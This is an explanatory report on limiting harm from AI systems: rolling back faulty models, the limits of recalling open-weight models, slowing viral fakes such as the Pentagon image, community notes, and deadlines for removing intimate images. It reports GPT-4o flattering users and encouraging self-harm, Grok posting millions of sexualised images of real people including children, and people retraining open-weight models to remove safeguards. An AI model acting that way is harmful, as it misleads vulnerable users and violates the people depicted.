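A restart test should also cover more than the original fault. A model trained on the prompts that exposed a problem will probably pass on those prompts. The test should therefore include new examples, to check whether the repair works more widely, and ordinary requests, to check whether it has broken anything else. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural concerns even when the metrics are good. Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update.

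### Models that nobody can recall

All these methods depend on someone controlling the computers that run the model. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can use it without sending the developer requests that it could refuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) contrasts a hosted model, which its developer could withdraw after evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. People download gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI cannot reverse its release.

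Repairs also depend on users, who decide whether to install the corrected version a developer publishes. Some prefer a less safe version, and people have already retrained thousands of open-weight text models to remove their safeguards.

Hosting sites can still take down the copies they hold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual misuse, though motivated users can find the files elsewhere or get them from someone who saved them. Cloud providers can stop offering the model as a service and close the accounts of customers who misuse it on rented machines. These cloud restrictions work best for models too large for most people to run at home. They work less well for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI designed to run on a single data-centre chip, and hardly at all for the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which can run on a good laptop. Providers may also not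 know which model a customer is running, since customers who rent machines usually install their own software.

Developers who cannot recall a released model can still try to trace its copies and how they are used. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes watermarks in a model's output and fingerprints that link altered copies to the original, though both are harder to maintain when users control the files. It also suggests monitoring publicly hosted copies and inferring likely misuse from the abuse that companies see on similar hosted models. These methods can help people detect a problem, but they cannot stop it.

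Open-weight models also limit what withdrawing a hosted model can achieve. Krikorian points out that two Chinese developers published capable models in the week Fable 5 went offline, one from the same Kimi K2.7 family that could find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Krikorian does not claim that they match Mythos. But after the suspension cut off Anthropic's customers, attackers could still use these models for any ability they share with Mythos.

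The same property protects users from a withdrawal they think unjustified. A government worried about losing access can keep an open-weight model on its own machines, and a benefits office can keep one as a fallback that nobody else can switch off. They would then have to find and correct the model's faults themselves, because no developer could roll it back for them.

A developer cannot fully withdraw an open-weight model once someone has downloaded it, so it could first offer the model as a hosted service for some weeks to look for problems. OpenAI identified the problem with its GPT-4o update within two days of public use. Users cannot retrain a hosted model to remove its safeguards, however, so the developer would have to try that itself before deciding whether to publish the files.

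## Slowing synthetic content while it is checked

Withdrawing an image generator does not stop the spread of pictures people have already made with it. When a photograph of a burst dam first appears, a platform may not know whether it is real, and deleting it immediately might remove a real warning. Slowing its spread gives someone time to check it, and does less damage than deleting it if the photograph turns out to be real.

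### How attention grows and fades

A post spreads when its author's followers share it with their own followers and when the platform's ranking software recommends it to others. That software usually ranks posts higher if they attract many early reactions, so sharing and recommendation reinforce each other.

Small changes in people's willingness to share can therefore have large effects. Suppose each share leads to an average of R further shares. If R is below 1, one initial share eventually produces

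1 / (1 − R)

shares, including itself. At R = 0.9 the total is 10. If a warning made everyone 24% less likely to share, R would fall to 0.68 and the total to about 3.2, a drop of 68%.

Attention to a post also fades, on some platforms within hours. A post's half-life is the time it takes to receive half of all the attention it will ever get. *Lifespan (Half-Life) of Social Media Posts* (Graffius, 2026) estimates average half-lives from 2025 data on engagement, such as likes, shares and comments, with 5.6 million posts.

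| Platform | Half-life of engagement |
|---|---|
| X (formerly Twitter) | 52 minutes |
| Facebook | 86 minutes |
| Reddit | 2.5 hours |
| Instagram | 18.3 hours |
| LinkedIn | 23.2 hours |
| YouTube | 10.6 days |

Graffius pooled data from many sources, so the figures are hard to check. The estimate for TikTok is zero minutes "with exceptions", so it is not useful for videos that go viral, which are the exceptions.

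Views measure exposure better than reactions do, because people can see a false picture without reacting to it. Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023), in *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, repeatedly recorded the view counts of about 5,000 tweets. The median tweet took 79.5 minutes to reach half of its first day's views, and the mean was 131.6 minutes. In a larger sample, views came fastest 72 seconds after posting.

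If half of all views occur by time h and attention decays exponentially, the share of views still preventable after a delay t is

2^(−t/h).

| Delay before anyone acts | Still preventable if h is 80 minutes | Still preventable if h is 6 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 84% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 59% | 89% |
| 3 hours | 21% | 71% |
| 26 hours | Almost none | 5% |
| 48 hours | Almost none | 0.4% |

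The formula is an approximation. Pfeffer and colleagues fitted two other curves to their data, one for tweets that soon stop gaining views and one for tweets with a long tail. Most tweets in their data also drew few views, with a median of seven after half an hour. A viral post can keep gaining views for much longer, so the six-hour column is probably the better guide to the posts that do the most harm.

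### The Pentagon image, minute by minute

On the morning of 22 May 2023, Twitter users began sharing a picture of black smoke beside a building and claiming there had been an explosion near the Pentagon. Hany Farid, a forensic expert at the University of California, Berkeley, later pointed to structural mistakes in the building and fence that are typical of AI-generated images.

| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
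|---|---|
| About 10:00 | The picture is circulating widely |
| 10:06 | @Deltaone, an account that posts market news, shares the claim |
| 10:10 | The US stock market has fallen by about 0.3% |
| 10:11 | The S&P 500 is back above its previous close |
| About 10:30 | The local fire department announces that there has been no explosion |

The Independent's *Fake AI image of Pentagon exploding goes viral on Twitter* gives the times of the @Deltaone post and the fall in prices. The 10:11 recovery time comes from a CNN report carried in NBC Palm Springs' *Verified Twitter accounts share fake image of explosion near Pentagon causing confusion* (2023). The Donut (2023), a newsletter, reports instead that prices slid for half an hour and recovered only after the denial. CNN's minute-by-minute figures are more specific and so more credible.

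The denial came quickly because officials could see the building. PolitiFact reports that local authorities debunked the claim within 20 minutes, and that one user who had posted the picture wrote after eleven minutes that there seemed to be no evidence of an attack. If the picture's views had a half-life of 80 minutes, about 80% of them could still have been prevented at 10:30. But by CNN's timing, the market had fallen and recovered well before then, so anyone who sold at 10:09 had already lost money. The intervention window for traders was about four minutes, which is much too short for any human check.

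The accounts that spread the picture also looked trustworthy. One was called "Bloomberg Feed" and had a verification badge. Another, belonging to the Russian state broadcaster RT, had more than three million followers and later deleted its post, according to Jamaica Observer's *Fake image of Pentagon explosion briefly sends jitters through stock market*.

### A false video that came back

On 3 November 2026 a video went viral on X that appeared to show an Iranian attack on a US aircraft carrier that day. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) identified it as an AI-generated clip that had been online for months. The fact-checking site had already debunked a different claim made with the same clip.

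The half-life formula describes a single post, and the decay starts over each time someone reposts the clip. By November the first post had presumably lost nearly all its audience, but someone could repost the clip with a new date in a minute and reach new viewers. The earlier fact check was still correct, but it did not stop the clip from spreading again.

Platforms can recognise recycled clips by using software to compare each upload with a library of known fakes. The comparison takes seconds and can still find matches after small changes such as cropping. The slow step, establishing that the clip is false, then has to happen only once. A match should trigger a check of the caption as well as the clip, since a news report about the hoax may contain the same footage.

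### Making people slower to share

A platform can limit forwarding without anyone judging whether a message is true. In April 2020, WhatsApp began letting users forward a message to only one chat at a time if it had already been forwarded through a chain of five or more chats. WhatsApp reported that the spread of such messages fell by 70%, a figure that covers true messages as well as false ones. Melo and colleagues (2019) had simulated an earlier, looser limit and found that it could delay false content considerably but could not stop highly viral content.

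Most other methods of slowing synthetic content do not work in private messaging. Because WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a chat can read them, the company cannot fact-check a picture or attach a correction to it. A counter that travels with the message still works. People can get around it by saving the picture and sending it as a new message, but the extra effort slows them down, which is the aim.

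Prompts ask people to think before they share. Pennycook and Rand (2022) pooled 20 experiments, which had about 27,000 participants in total, in which some people first saw a prompt to consider accuracy. The prompts reduced people's stated intention to share false headlines by about 10% relative to the control group and had little effect on their intention to share true ones.

A warning about a specific post seems to have more effect. In 2021 TikTok tested a label for videos that fact-checkers had been unable to verify, together with a prompt that appeared when someone tried to share one. TikTok reported that sharing fell by 24% and likes by 7%. Such a label suits the first hours of a crisis particularly well, because the platform only has to tell users that nobody has confirmed the video. It could label the video of the burst dam within minutes, and the label would be accurate even if the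 dam had really burst.

Twitter tried a less selective prompt before the 2020 US election. When users pressed "retweet", a box opened for them to add a comment first, and total sharing fell by 20%. The company dropped the prompt that December. The prompt had slowed the sharing of all posts equally, and many of the added comments were a single word.

### Pausing recommendation

A viral circuit breaker stops a platform's software from recommending a post whose views have passed a threshold until someone has checked it. People can still find the post and share it. The idea was modeled on trading halts in stock markets. Ellen Goodman, a law professor, and Karen Kornbluh, a former US diplomat, promoted it in 2020. Their Heinrich Böll Foundation commentary, *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation*, notes that Facebook was reportedly piloting a circuit breaker.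 The Center for American Progress, a think tank, proposed a narrower version for the coronavirus pandemic that would apply only to trending posts with known signs of misinformation and send them for rapid review.

A threshold based on views can act much earlier than one based on complaints. X posts that received a published correction in 2023 would have averaged about 2.9 million views without it. A breaker set at 100,000 views would have tripped before about 97% of those views.

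The platform can slow a post instead of pausing it. Suppose a check takes three hours and the half-life of a post's views is 80 minutes. At normal speed, 79% of the views would occur before the check finished. If the platform cut distribution to a tenth of its normal pace, and this delayed views without losing any, only 14% would. The Integrity Institute's *Flatten Virality Curves* suggests a similar limit on comments, which would let the number of people commenting on a very popular post at most double from one day to the next.

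There is little evidence from real platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2022) used 10.5 million tweets to model how false claims spread on Twitter during the 2020 US election. In their simulations, circuit breakers, prompts and other common measures did little on their own, but a combination of modest measures reduced the spread substantially. Pausing recommendations would also not have kept the Pentagon picture from RT's followers, who could receive it directly.

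#### When the news is true

News of a real dam burst would spread just as fast as news of a fake one, and a three-hour delay could lead to deaths. Exempting trusted accounts could reduce this risk, but the exemption would have to depend on a confirmed identity, such as that of a fire service. The Pentagon picture came from accounts that looked trustworthy, and anyone can buy a badge.

Facebook's experience illustrates the political risk of slowing content before it is checked. In October 2020 it reduced the distribution of a New York Post story about the laptop of Hunter Biden, whose father was running for president, while it waited for fact-checkers. The story was hard to verify from outside and the election was less than three weeks away, so a reduction meant to be temporary could have lasted until most people had voted. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told Congress that the company should not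 have demoted the story, and that it no longer demoted posts in the United States while waiting for a fact check.

Both cases support a pause that ends automatically after an hour or two unless a reviewer has found evidence that the post is false. This protects true stories but releases some false ones that take longer to check. A platform could keep an "unconfirmed" label on posts still being checked after the pause ends.

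Platforms also lose money when they slow popular posts. Fortune (2020) reports that Kornbluh thinks this tension leads them to err on the side of waiting. Much of the harm from a false post falls on others.

### Labels and detectors

Provenance labels record where a picture or video came from. One kind, Content Credentials, is a digitally signed record attached to the file, naming the tool that made the file and listing later edits. Another kind, a watermark, is a visible mark or an invisible pattern in the image itself. Both are available as soon as the file exists, so detection could take seconds.

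The signed record is easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. Platforms may also ignore it. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a description that they had to open. Invisible watermarks survive screenshots better, but someone has to look for them with the right detector, and many open-weight generators don't add watermarks.

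People also overlook AI labels that have not been removed. A viral clip supposedly showed workers clearing an encampment in Madrid after Spain's 2026 election. Lead Stories' *Video Does NOT Show Madrid Encampment Being Cleaned Up After Spanish Elections* (2026) found that the clip predated the election and carried the watermark that OpenAI adds to AI-generated content. In November, a video of a crowd chanting "Deport" in Gosport, England, needed a fact check even though its caption labelled it as AI-generated, according to Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Of Gosport Anti-Immigration Protest Is AI-Generated* (2026). Earlier real protests in the town made the video easier to believe.

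Labels that people do notice can also mislead them. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing, even when it was true. Labelling it false had about three times the effect. An "AI-generated" label therefore does little against a dangerous falsehood and unfairly discredits accurate material. Once labels are common, people may also assume that an unlabelled fake is real.

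Automated detectors look for traces that generators leave in pixels or sound, so they need no cooperation from whoever made the file. They perform worse on unfamiliar material. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) collected fakes that were circulating online in 2024 and tested leading open-source detectors on them. The detectors' AUROC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older test sets. Commercial detectors did better than the open-source ones but worse than expert human analysts. Both generators and detectors have changed since, and each new generator can lower detectors' performance again.

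False alarms limit where a platform can use detectors. Suppose a detector catches 90% of deceptive fakes and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. If one upload in 1,000 is a deceptive fake, fewer than 2% of the detector's flags are correct. If the platform instead runs the detector only on posts that have tripped a circuit breaker, and one in ten of those is a deceptive fake, two-thirds of the flags are correct. A detector is therefore much more useful for deciding which paused posts a person should check first than for screening every upload. It cannot show whether the claim attached to an image or video is true, since real footage with a false date contains no trace of AI.

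### Notes written by users

On X, volunteers can propose a short correction, called a community note, to any post. Other volunteers rate it, and X shows it under the post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Meta adopted X's algorithm in 2025, when it ended its professional fact-checking in the United States.

The main part of X's algorithm, as described by Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, predicts each rating as

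overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint).

A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The last term accounts for support a note gets only because raters share its political viewpoint. To appear, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40, a viewpoint score between −0.5 and 0.5, and enough ratings to pass several other checks.

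The algorithm also pulls the helpfulness score of a note with few ratings towards zero. For a note with k ratings, the average support beyond what generosity and politics predict must be at least

0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k).

That is 0.76 with 10 ratings but 0.47 with 50. The rule helps prevent a few friends from pushing a note through, but it also delays good notes. Laprevotte found that a third of the notes held back only by their helpfulness score would pass if further ratings resembled those they already had. However, 44% of the older notes in this position received no further usable ratings after their first day.

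According to Laprevotte, X publishes about 9% of proposed Community Notes, on average 26 hours after the post. By then, 5% of a post's views are still preventable if their half-life is six hours, and almost none if it is 80 minutes. Professional fact-checkers can be slower. During the 2022 US midterm elections, the median fact check appeared four days after the false story.

#### What a note achieves

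In *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) tracked 40,078 posts with proposed notes in the spring of 2023, of which 6,757 had a note published. They compared each of these 6,757 posts with a weighted combination of posts whose notes were never published. They chose the weights so that the combination's views, likes, replies and reposts matched those of the noted post until its note was published. The difference after publication is the estimated effect of the note.

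Over the next 48 hours, notes cut new reposts by 46.1%, new likes by 44.1% and new views by 13.5%. Counting all engagement since the posts first appeared, the reductions were only 11.6%, 13.3% and 5.5%, mostly because the notes appeared late.

| Time from post to note | Cut in later reposts | Cut in all reposts | Reposts still to come when the note appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 24.9% | 50% |
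| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 12.3% | 28% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 4.3% | 11% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 0.1% | About 2% |

The last column comes from dividing the third by the second. If reposts decay exponentially, the middle two rows imply a half-life between 6.5 and 15 hours, far longer than an ordinary tweet's. Posts that earn a published note are unusually popular, because obscure posts rarely attract enough raters. The posts that got the fastest notes may also have differed in other ways, so speed may not explain the whole pattern.

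Notes had larger effects on posts with pictures or video than on text-only posts, and some of the largest effects were on posts where the note's writer had raised a concern about altered media. This is encouraging for synthetic content. But a note reduces views much less than it reduces sharing, and people who have seen a false picture may come to believe it later even if they doubted it at first.

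#### Since AI began drafting notes

X began letting AI programs write Community Notes in September 2025, but people still rate the notes. In the first seven months, X showed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones, according to the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. The median time from writing a note to a verdict was about the same, at 6.0 hours for AI and 6.3 for people, because both kinds of notes wait for ratings from the same volunteers.

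Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, report that X was showing 86% more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier. They work on the programme and built its largest AI writer, which in June produced 52% of the notes shown while using 22% of the ratings. It deletes drafts that early raters dislike, so volunteers can spend their time rating better ones.

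An AI note writer can start only when X sends it a post, which happens after users have signalled doubt, for example by requesting a note. X sorts these posts into four feeds. The smaller feeds require stronger signals, which take longer to accumulate.

| Feed, June 2026 | Posts a day | Median age of a post on arrival | Share of posts with a published human note that the feed included |
|---|---|---|---|
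| Small | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
| XL | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

A post that arrives after about three hours and then waits six for a verdict gets its note after nine. With a half-life of six hours, 35% of its views are still preventable, an improvement on 5%. But the two delays are medians from different periods, and most proposed notes never reach a verdict. A tenth of the posts in the largest feed arrive within nine minutes, so nearly all of their remaining delay comes from the rating.

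AI writers are also weakest on synthetic content. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones. Raters generally preferred the AI notes, especially on health and conspiracy theories, but the advantage was minimal on posts about AI-generated content. The AI writer could search the web but had no reverse image search or watermark detector, which Li and Bakker suggest adding. Raters also marked its notes as unnecessary more often than human ones, partly because it tried to correct jokes.

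A few bot operators now have great influence over what gets corrected. Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* warns that the bots' languages and topics reflect how their owners set them up. Volunteers' votes limit this influence because no bot can publish a note without them, but volunteers can only rate the notes that people or bots write.

Publishing a note sooner means accepting less evidence. Laprevotte proposes showing a note once its ratings are at least as strong, on eight measures, as those of several notes that X has already published. In a replay of ten months of X's data, this rule published notes a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did, among notes that both published. The rule also made it easier for coordinated accounts to get notes published. Five such accounts could get 17.7% of their chosen notes published, compared with 4.0% under X's own algorithm,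 although it was harder for a single account to suppress a note.

Community notes are hardest to rely on in a crisis, because people need corrections fastest when raters are most divided. VOX-Pol's *Crowd-Sourced Content Moderation* reports that Demos, a British think tank, found notes were largely invisible to users during the UK riots of summer 2024. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions, advised the company in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* not to introduce notes in countries experiencing a crisis or long conflict. The board cited the delays and the risk that armed groups or governments would coordinate their ratings.

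For the burst dam, a statement from someone who can see the dam would be faster than a vote. The platform could confirm the accounts of the dam's operator and the fire service in advance, then attach their statement to every copy of the picture it can recognise. In the Pentagon case, officials made such a statement in less than half an hour, but people who saw the picture had to come across the statement themselves.

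## Removing synthetic content and restricting its generator

A statement from the fire service can undo much of the harm of a fake picture of a dam burst, because the harm depends on people believing it. But a fake nude picture can humiliate the person it shows even if every viewer knows that AI made it, so a correction does little for that person, who needs the picture removed. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, says in its *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse that victims struggle to get such content removed and fear that it will resurface.

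Several countries now set deadlines for removing intimate images shared without the consent of the person in them. These laws cover AI-generated images as well as real ones.

### From report to appeal

Suppose a pupil uses an app to turn a photograph of a teacher into a fake nude and posts it on a discussion site. The teacher first has to send the site a valid report. In the United States, the Take It Down Act requires the report to include a signature, enough information to find the picture, a good-faith statement that it was published without consent, and contact details. Playboy's *Report and Remove Nonconsensual Intimate Images (TAKE IT DOWN Act)* lists these requirements for the company's own site. Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also requires the person reporting to declare that they are the person shown or act for that person. Neither law requires proof of identity.

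The site then checks the reporter and the picture. Under the British law, the site need not remove the picture if it considers that the picture is not an unlawful intimate image, or that the reporter is neither the person shown nor acting for them. Proving identity can be awkward, since the teacher may not want to send a passport to a site that is displaying the fake. In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026), the UK government kept the power to require particular evidence later if experience shows it is needed.

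If the site accepts the report, it has to delete the image file and any smaller preview copies as well as the post, because the file may have its own web address and the previews may be stored elsewhere on the site. Search engines can keep displaying the picture, so the British deadline applies to them too. The site then looks for other copies. American platforms must remove known identical copies, while British law extends to any content the platform identifies as "the same, or substantially the same", which could include a cropped version.

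Both the person who reported the content and the person who posted it may disagree with a platform's decision. The British law requires a fast complaints procedure for people who reported an image, but not for people whose posts were removed. The EU's Digital Services Act treats the two more equally. Most platforms must explain a removal to the person who posted the content, and both that person and the one who reported it have at least six months to challenge the decision for free. The American law gives the person who posted the content no right of appeal, and it protects platforms from liability when they remove lawful content in good faith.

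### Finding copies by fingerprint

Platforms search for copies by comparing hashes, which are short digital fingerprints computed from each file. Two different files almost never have the same cryptographic hash. But changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so anyone can defeat the comparison by saving the picture at slightly lower quality.

A perceptual hash gives similar pictures similar fingerprints. One simple method works as follows:

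1. Shrink the picture to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down.
2. Compare each square with its neighbour on the right, and write 1 if the left one is brighter and 0 if not. This gives 64 digits.
3. Count the positions at which two fingerprints differ, and declare a match if the count is no higher than a chosen threshold.

Light compression changes only a few of the 64 digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32. A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also produces more false matches. Suppose a platform compares ten million uploads a day with a million stored fingerprints. If the digits of unrelated pictures were random, a threshold of 6 would give about 45 false matches a day and a threshold of 10 about 100,000. Longer fingerprints, such as the 256-digit ones that Meta's free PDQ software produces, make chance matches far rarer, but some false matches remain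 because real pictures often share a layout.

Larger edits can still prevent a match. Mirroring the picture reverses the comparisons between squares, and cropping or rotating it moves every square. A platform can also store fingerprints of mirrored and rotated versions, but each extra fingerprint increases the chance of a false match.

If the pupil asks the app for another fake of the teacher in a different pose, matching will miss it because its fingerprint will have nothing in common with the first fake's. To find new fakes of the same person, a platform would have to run face recognition on everyone's uploads, which would invade the privacy of far more people than it protected.

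#### Blocking a picture before anyone posts it

StopNCII, a database run by the British charity SWGfL, lets people create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on their own device, without uploading the image. Participating platforms can then use the fingerprint to block the image before anyone shares it. Ofcom (2026) told platforms to have fingerprint-matching technology in place by 30 September 2026, or to show that they can curb such images equally well by other means.

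To protect privacy, nobody at the database sees the picture, so someone could submit the fingerprint of an embarrassing but lawful news photograph. Ofcom's *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for user-to-user services* (2026) addresses this by having platforms review the content the first time an unverified fingerprint matches. Platforms may remove later matches automatically if they have enough confidence in their systems, but human moderators should still check a suitable proportion.

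Platforms should also discard fingerprints that turn out to be wrong. Ofcom asks them to do so only when a fingerprint exactly matches an innocent picture, or when they have other good grounds. If the innocent picture only resembles the original, the fingerprint may still belong to a real abusive image. The measure covers public posts, so it does not apply to pictures that pupils share in a private chat.

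### What starts the clock

Deadlines that look similar can start at different moments and leave different people to judge the content.

| Rules | Time limit | What starts the clock | Who judges the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | 48 hours | A valid request from the person shown or a representative | The platform |
| UK Online Safety Act, as amended in 2026 | As soon as reasonably practicable, and within 48 hours | A valid report from the person shown or a representative | The platform |
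| India, official orders | 3 hours | An order from a court or authorised official | The court or official |
| India, complaints about intimate images | 2 hours | A complaint from the person shown or a representative | The platform |
| EU Digital Services Act | No fixed limit, but the platform must act "expeditiously" | Knowledge of illegal content, which a precise enough notice can provide | The platform |

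India's limits took effect on 20 February 2026. *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026) notes that they apply to all content, not only AI-made posts, and replaced limits of 24 to 36 hours. According to Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, the three-hour limit applies to content that authorities want removed. The EU's one-hour limit for terrorist content also starts with an official order.

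None of these deadlines runs from the time the picture is posted. If the teacher discovers and reports the fake after three weeks, a platform that removes it 47 hours later has met the American and British deadlines. Even a prompt report may come too late to prevent most of the views. If half of a post's remaining views occur every six hours, removing it after 48 hours prevents less than 1% of the total. The deadline helps more with pictures that would otherwise stay on a website for years, where a new employer or partner might find them.

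The American and British limits also differ in what counts as a breach. American platforms must meet the limit for each valid request. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms, are you ready to take it down* warns that one complaint showing a valid request and an image still online is enough to prove a violation. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the penalty at $53,088 per violation. British platforms must operate "proportionate systems and processes" designed to meet the limit, so one late removal does not necessarily break the law. British fines can reach 10% of worldwide revenue, and anyone who ignores an Ofcom decision on intimate images without a reasonable excuse commits a crime.

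#### Enforcement so far

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the platform duties on 19 May 2026. By the next day it had sent warning letters to a dozen websites, according to Newsroom America (2026). It also collects complaints from the public. Its guidance to platforms, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026), suggests numbering each request so that victims can track it.

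Britain's 48-hour duty took effect on 29 June, and Ofcom plans to consult by the end of the year on how its codes should reflect the duty. Ofcom's enforcement has so far focused on fingerprint matching. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October the regulator had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two pornography sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked visitors from Britain. Blocking keeps users in Britain from seeing the images but leaves a British victim's picture visible in the rest of the world.

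These figures count what regulators have done, and do not reveal how quickly images come down.

### Grok and the pictures it posted

Grok, xAI's chatbot, has an account on the social network X and can reply to users in public. On 29 December 2025, X introduced a feature for editing pictures with Grok. Within days, users were having it alter pictures of real people, including children, to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn (2026) recount that Elon Musk, who controls both companies, encouraged the trend by having Grok make such a picture of him.

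| Date | X's restrictions | Regulators' actions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January 2026 | | Ofcom contacts X and gives it until 9 January to explain itself |
| 9 January | Only paying users can generate images through Grok on X | |
| 10–11 January | | Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily block Grok |
| 12 January | | Ofcom opens a formal investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces that Grok will no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for paying users | |
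| 26 January | | The European Commission opens a formal investigation into X |
| 3 February | | Ofcom determines that it has no jurisdiction over xAI in this case |
| 17 February | | Ofcom announces that it will test X and Grok using its own accounts |
| 14 October | | Ofcom narrows its investigation to X's duties on illegal content and on complaints and reporting |

Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* gives the dates of X's restrictions. RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns* describes the January deadline, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists Ofcom's later steps.

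#### How many images

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok posted publicly on X over 11 days. It used AI to help classify them and counted 12,995, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That share suggests about three million sexualised images in total.

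With a sample that large, sampling error could change the total by only about 30,000 in either direction. The definition of "sexualised" affects the total much more. CCDH counted people in swimwear as sexualised, and Particle.news' *Estimate Puts Grok's Sexualized Outputs at 3 Million in 11 Days* notes that CCDH did not assess whether they had consented. Some users may have edited pictures of themselves. The New York Times (2026) counted only sexualised images of women and gave a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, or 41% of posts. Neither figure is a count of illegal images, but both suggest there were too many images for any team of moderators to review individually as they appeared.

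CCDH also classified 101 images in its sample as sexualised images of children, which implies about 23,000 in total. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

#### What the restrictions missed

Charging for the tool meant fewer people could use it, but those who paid could still make the same pictures. Even after the stricter rule of 14 January, the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people in photographs, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. The rule also did not apply to pictures Grok had already posted, and 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still publicly accessible on X on 15 January.

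X could have acted faster on these images than on most abusive content because Grok had posted them from its own account, where X could find them without waiting for reports. X could have hidden every picture Grok had edited since 29 December and restored the harmless ones after review. Users with innocent edits would have lost them for a few days, but that is much less harmful than continuing to display sexualised images of children.

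Ofcom had the power to act only against the social network. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) explains that the Online Safety Act does not cover a chatbot if its users cannot interact with one another, it does not search several websites or databases, and it does not generate pornography. Parliament has since given ministers the power to extend the Act to AI services. Winston Taylor's *Online Safety Regime Extended By Children's Wellbeing And Schools Act* (2026) states that the government must report on its progress by 31 December 2026.

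The investigation of X was still open in October, nine months after it began. Ofcom has to gather evidence, issue a provisional decision and hear the company's response before reaching a final one. These steps make a wrong decision less likely but are much too slow to limit a surge that produced most of its images in under two weeks. The effective pressure in January came from publicity, the threat of penalties and countries that blocked the service.

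### Stopping new images and removing old ones

Restricting a generator can prevent new images, but those already posted have to be removed separately. CCDH's estimate works out at about 270,000 sexualised images a day from Grok, so restricting it four days earlier might have prevented about a million. Deleting the images already posted would have helped the people in them, but without a restriction Grok could have made new ones in seconds.

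| Measure | New images | Copies already online | Saved copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict a hosted generator | Prevents those that the restriction covers | No effect | No effect |
| Delete a reported post | No effect | Removes that copy | No effect |
| Match fingerprints | Usually no effect, because a new image has a new fingerprint | Finds close copies on participating platforms | Can block a later upload |
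| Ban the supply of generators | Makes them harder to obtain | No effect | No effect |

When staff are short, the company should restrict the generator before deleting its output, because a generator running at full speed will keep producing more while staff work on the deletions.

A company cannot restrict an open-weight generator that people already run on their own computers. Governments can still act against those who adapt or distribute such tools. Since 29 June 2026, making or supplying a generator of fake intimate images has been a crime in Britain. According to Osborne Clarke, the offence covers programs, services and "information in electronic form", and this last term seems broad enough to include the files of a model adapted for this purpose. Prosecutors could pursue someone who publishes such files. A hosting site that learns of them must remove them promptly to keep its legal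 protection, but copies that people have already downloaded would still work.

Laws against generators also have to distinguish tools made for abuse from general image editors that someone could misuse. Minnesota passed a ban on "nudification" technology, and xAI sued in July 2026 to block it. Masnick (2026) condemns both the apps and Grok's conduct but considers the law badly drafted, much too broad and probably unconstitutional.

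Punishing individual users avoids that difficulty. Masnick and colleagues report that police have arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them. Such arrests may deter others, but they happen after the image has been made. Arrests are also harder when the user runs an open-weight model at home, because no company sees the request.

A court can order offenders to delete their copies only if the law gives it that power. Britain's 2026 Act would do so and would punish refusal with up to five years in prison, but that part is not yet in force. The order would bind only the offender, not classmates who had saved the picture.

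### How fast is too fast

Short deadlines are most justified for intimate images. Every additional viewer may add to the harm, and the person shown usually knows whether they agreed to publication. The public rarely needs to see the picture, so a mistaken removal usually does little harm. The site can restore the post a week later if the teacher's report turns out to be wrong, but waiting a week to act on a correct report could let the whole school see the fake. SWGfL's research suggests that more than 369,000 women in Britain experience intimate image abuse each year. If platforms had no duty to remove the images, each of these women would have to persuade one site after another to take them down.

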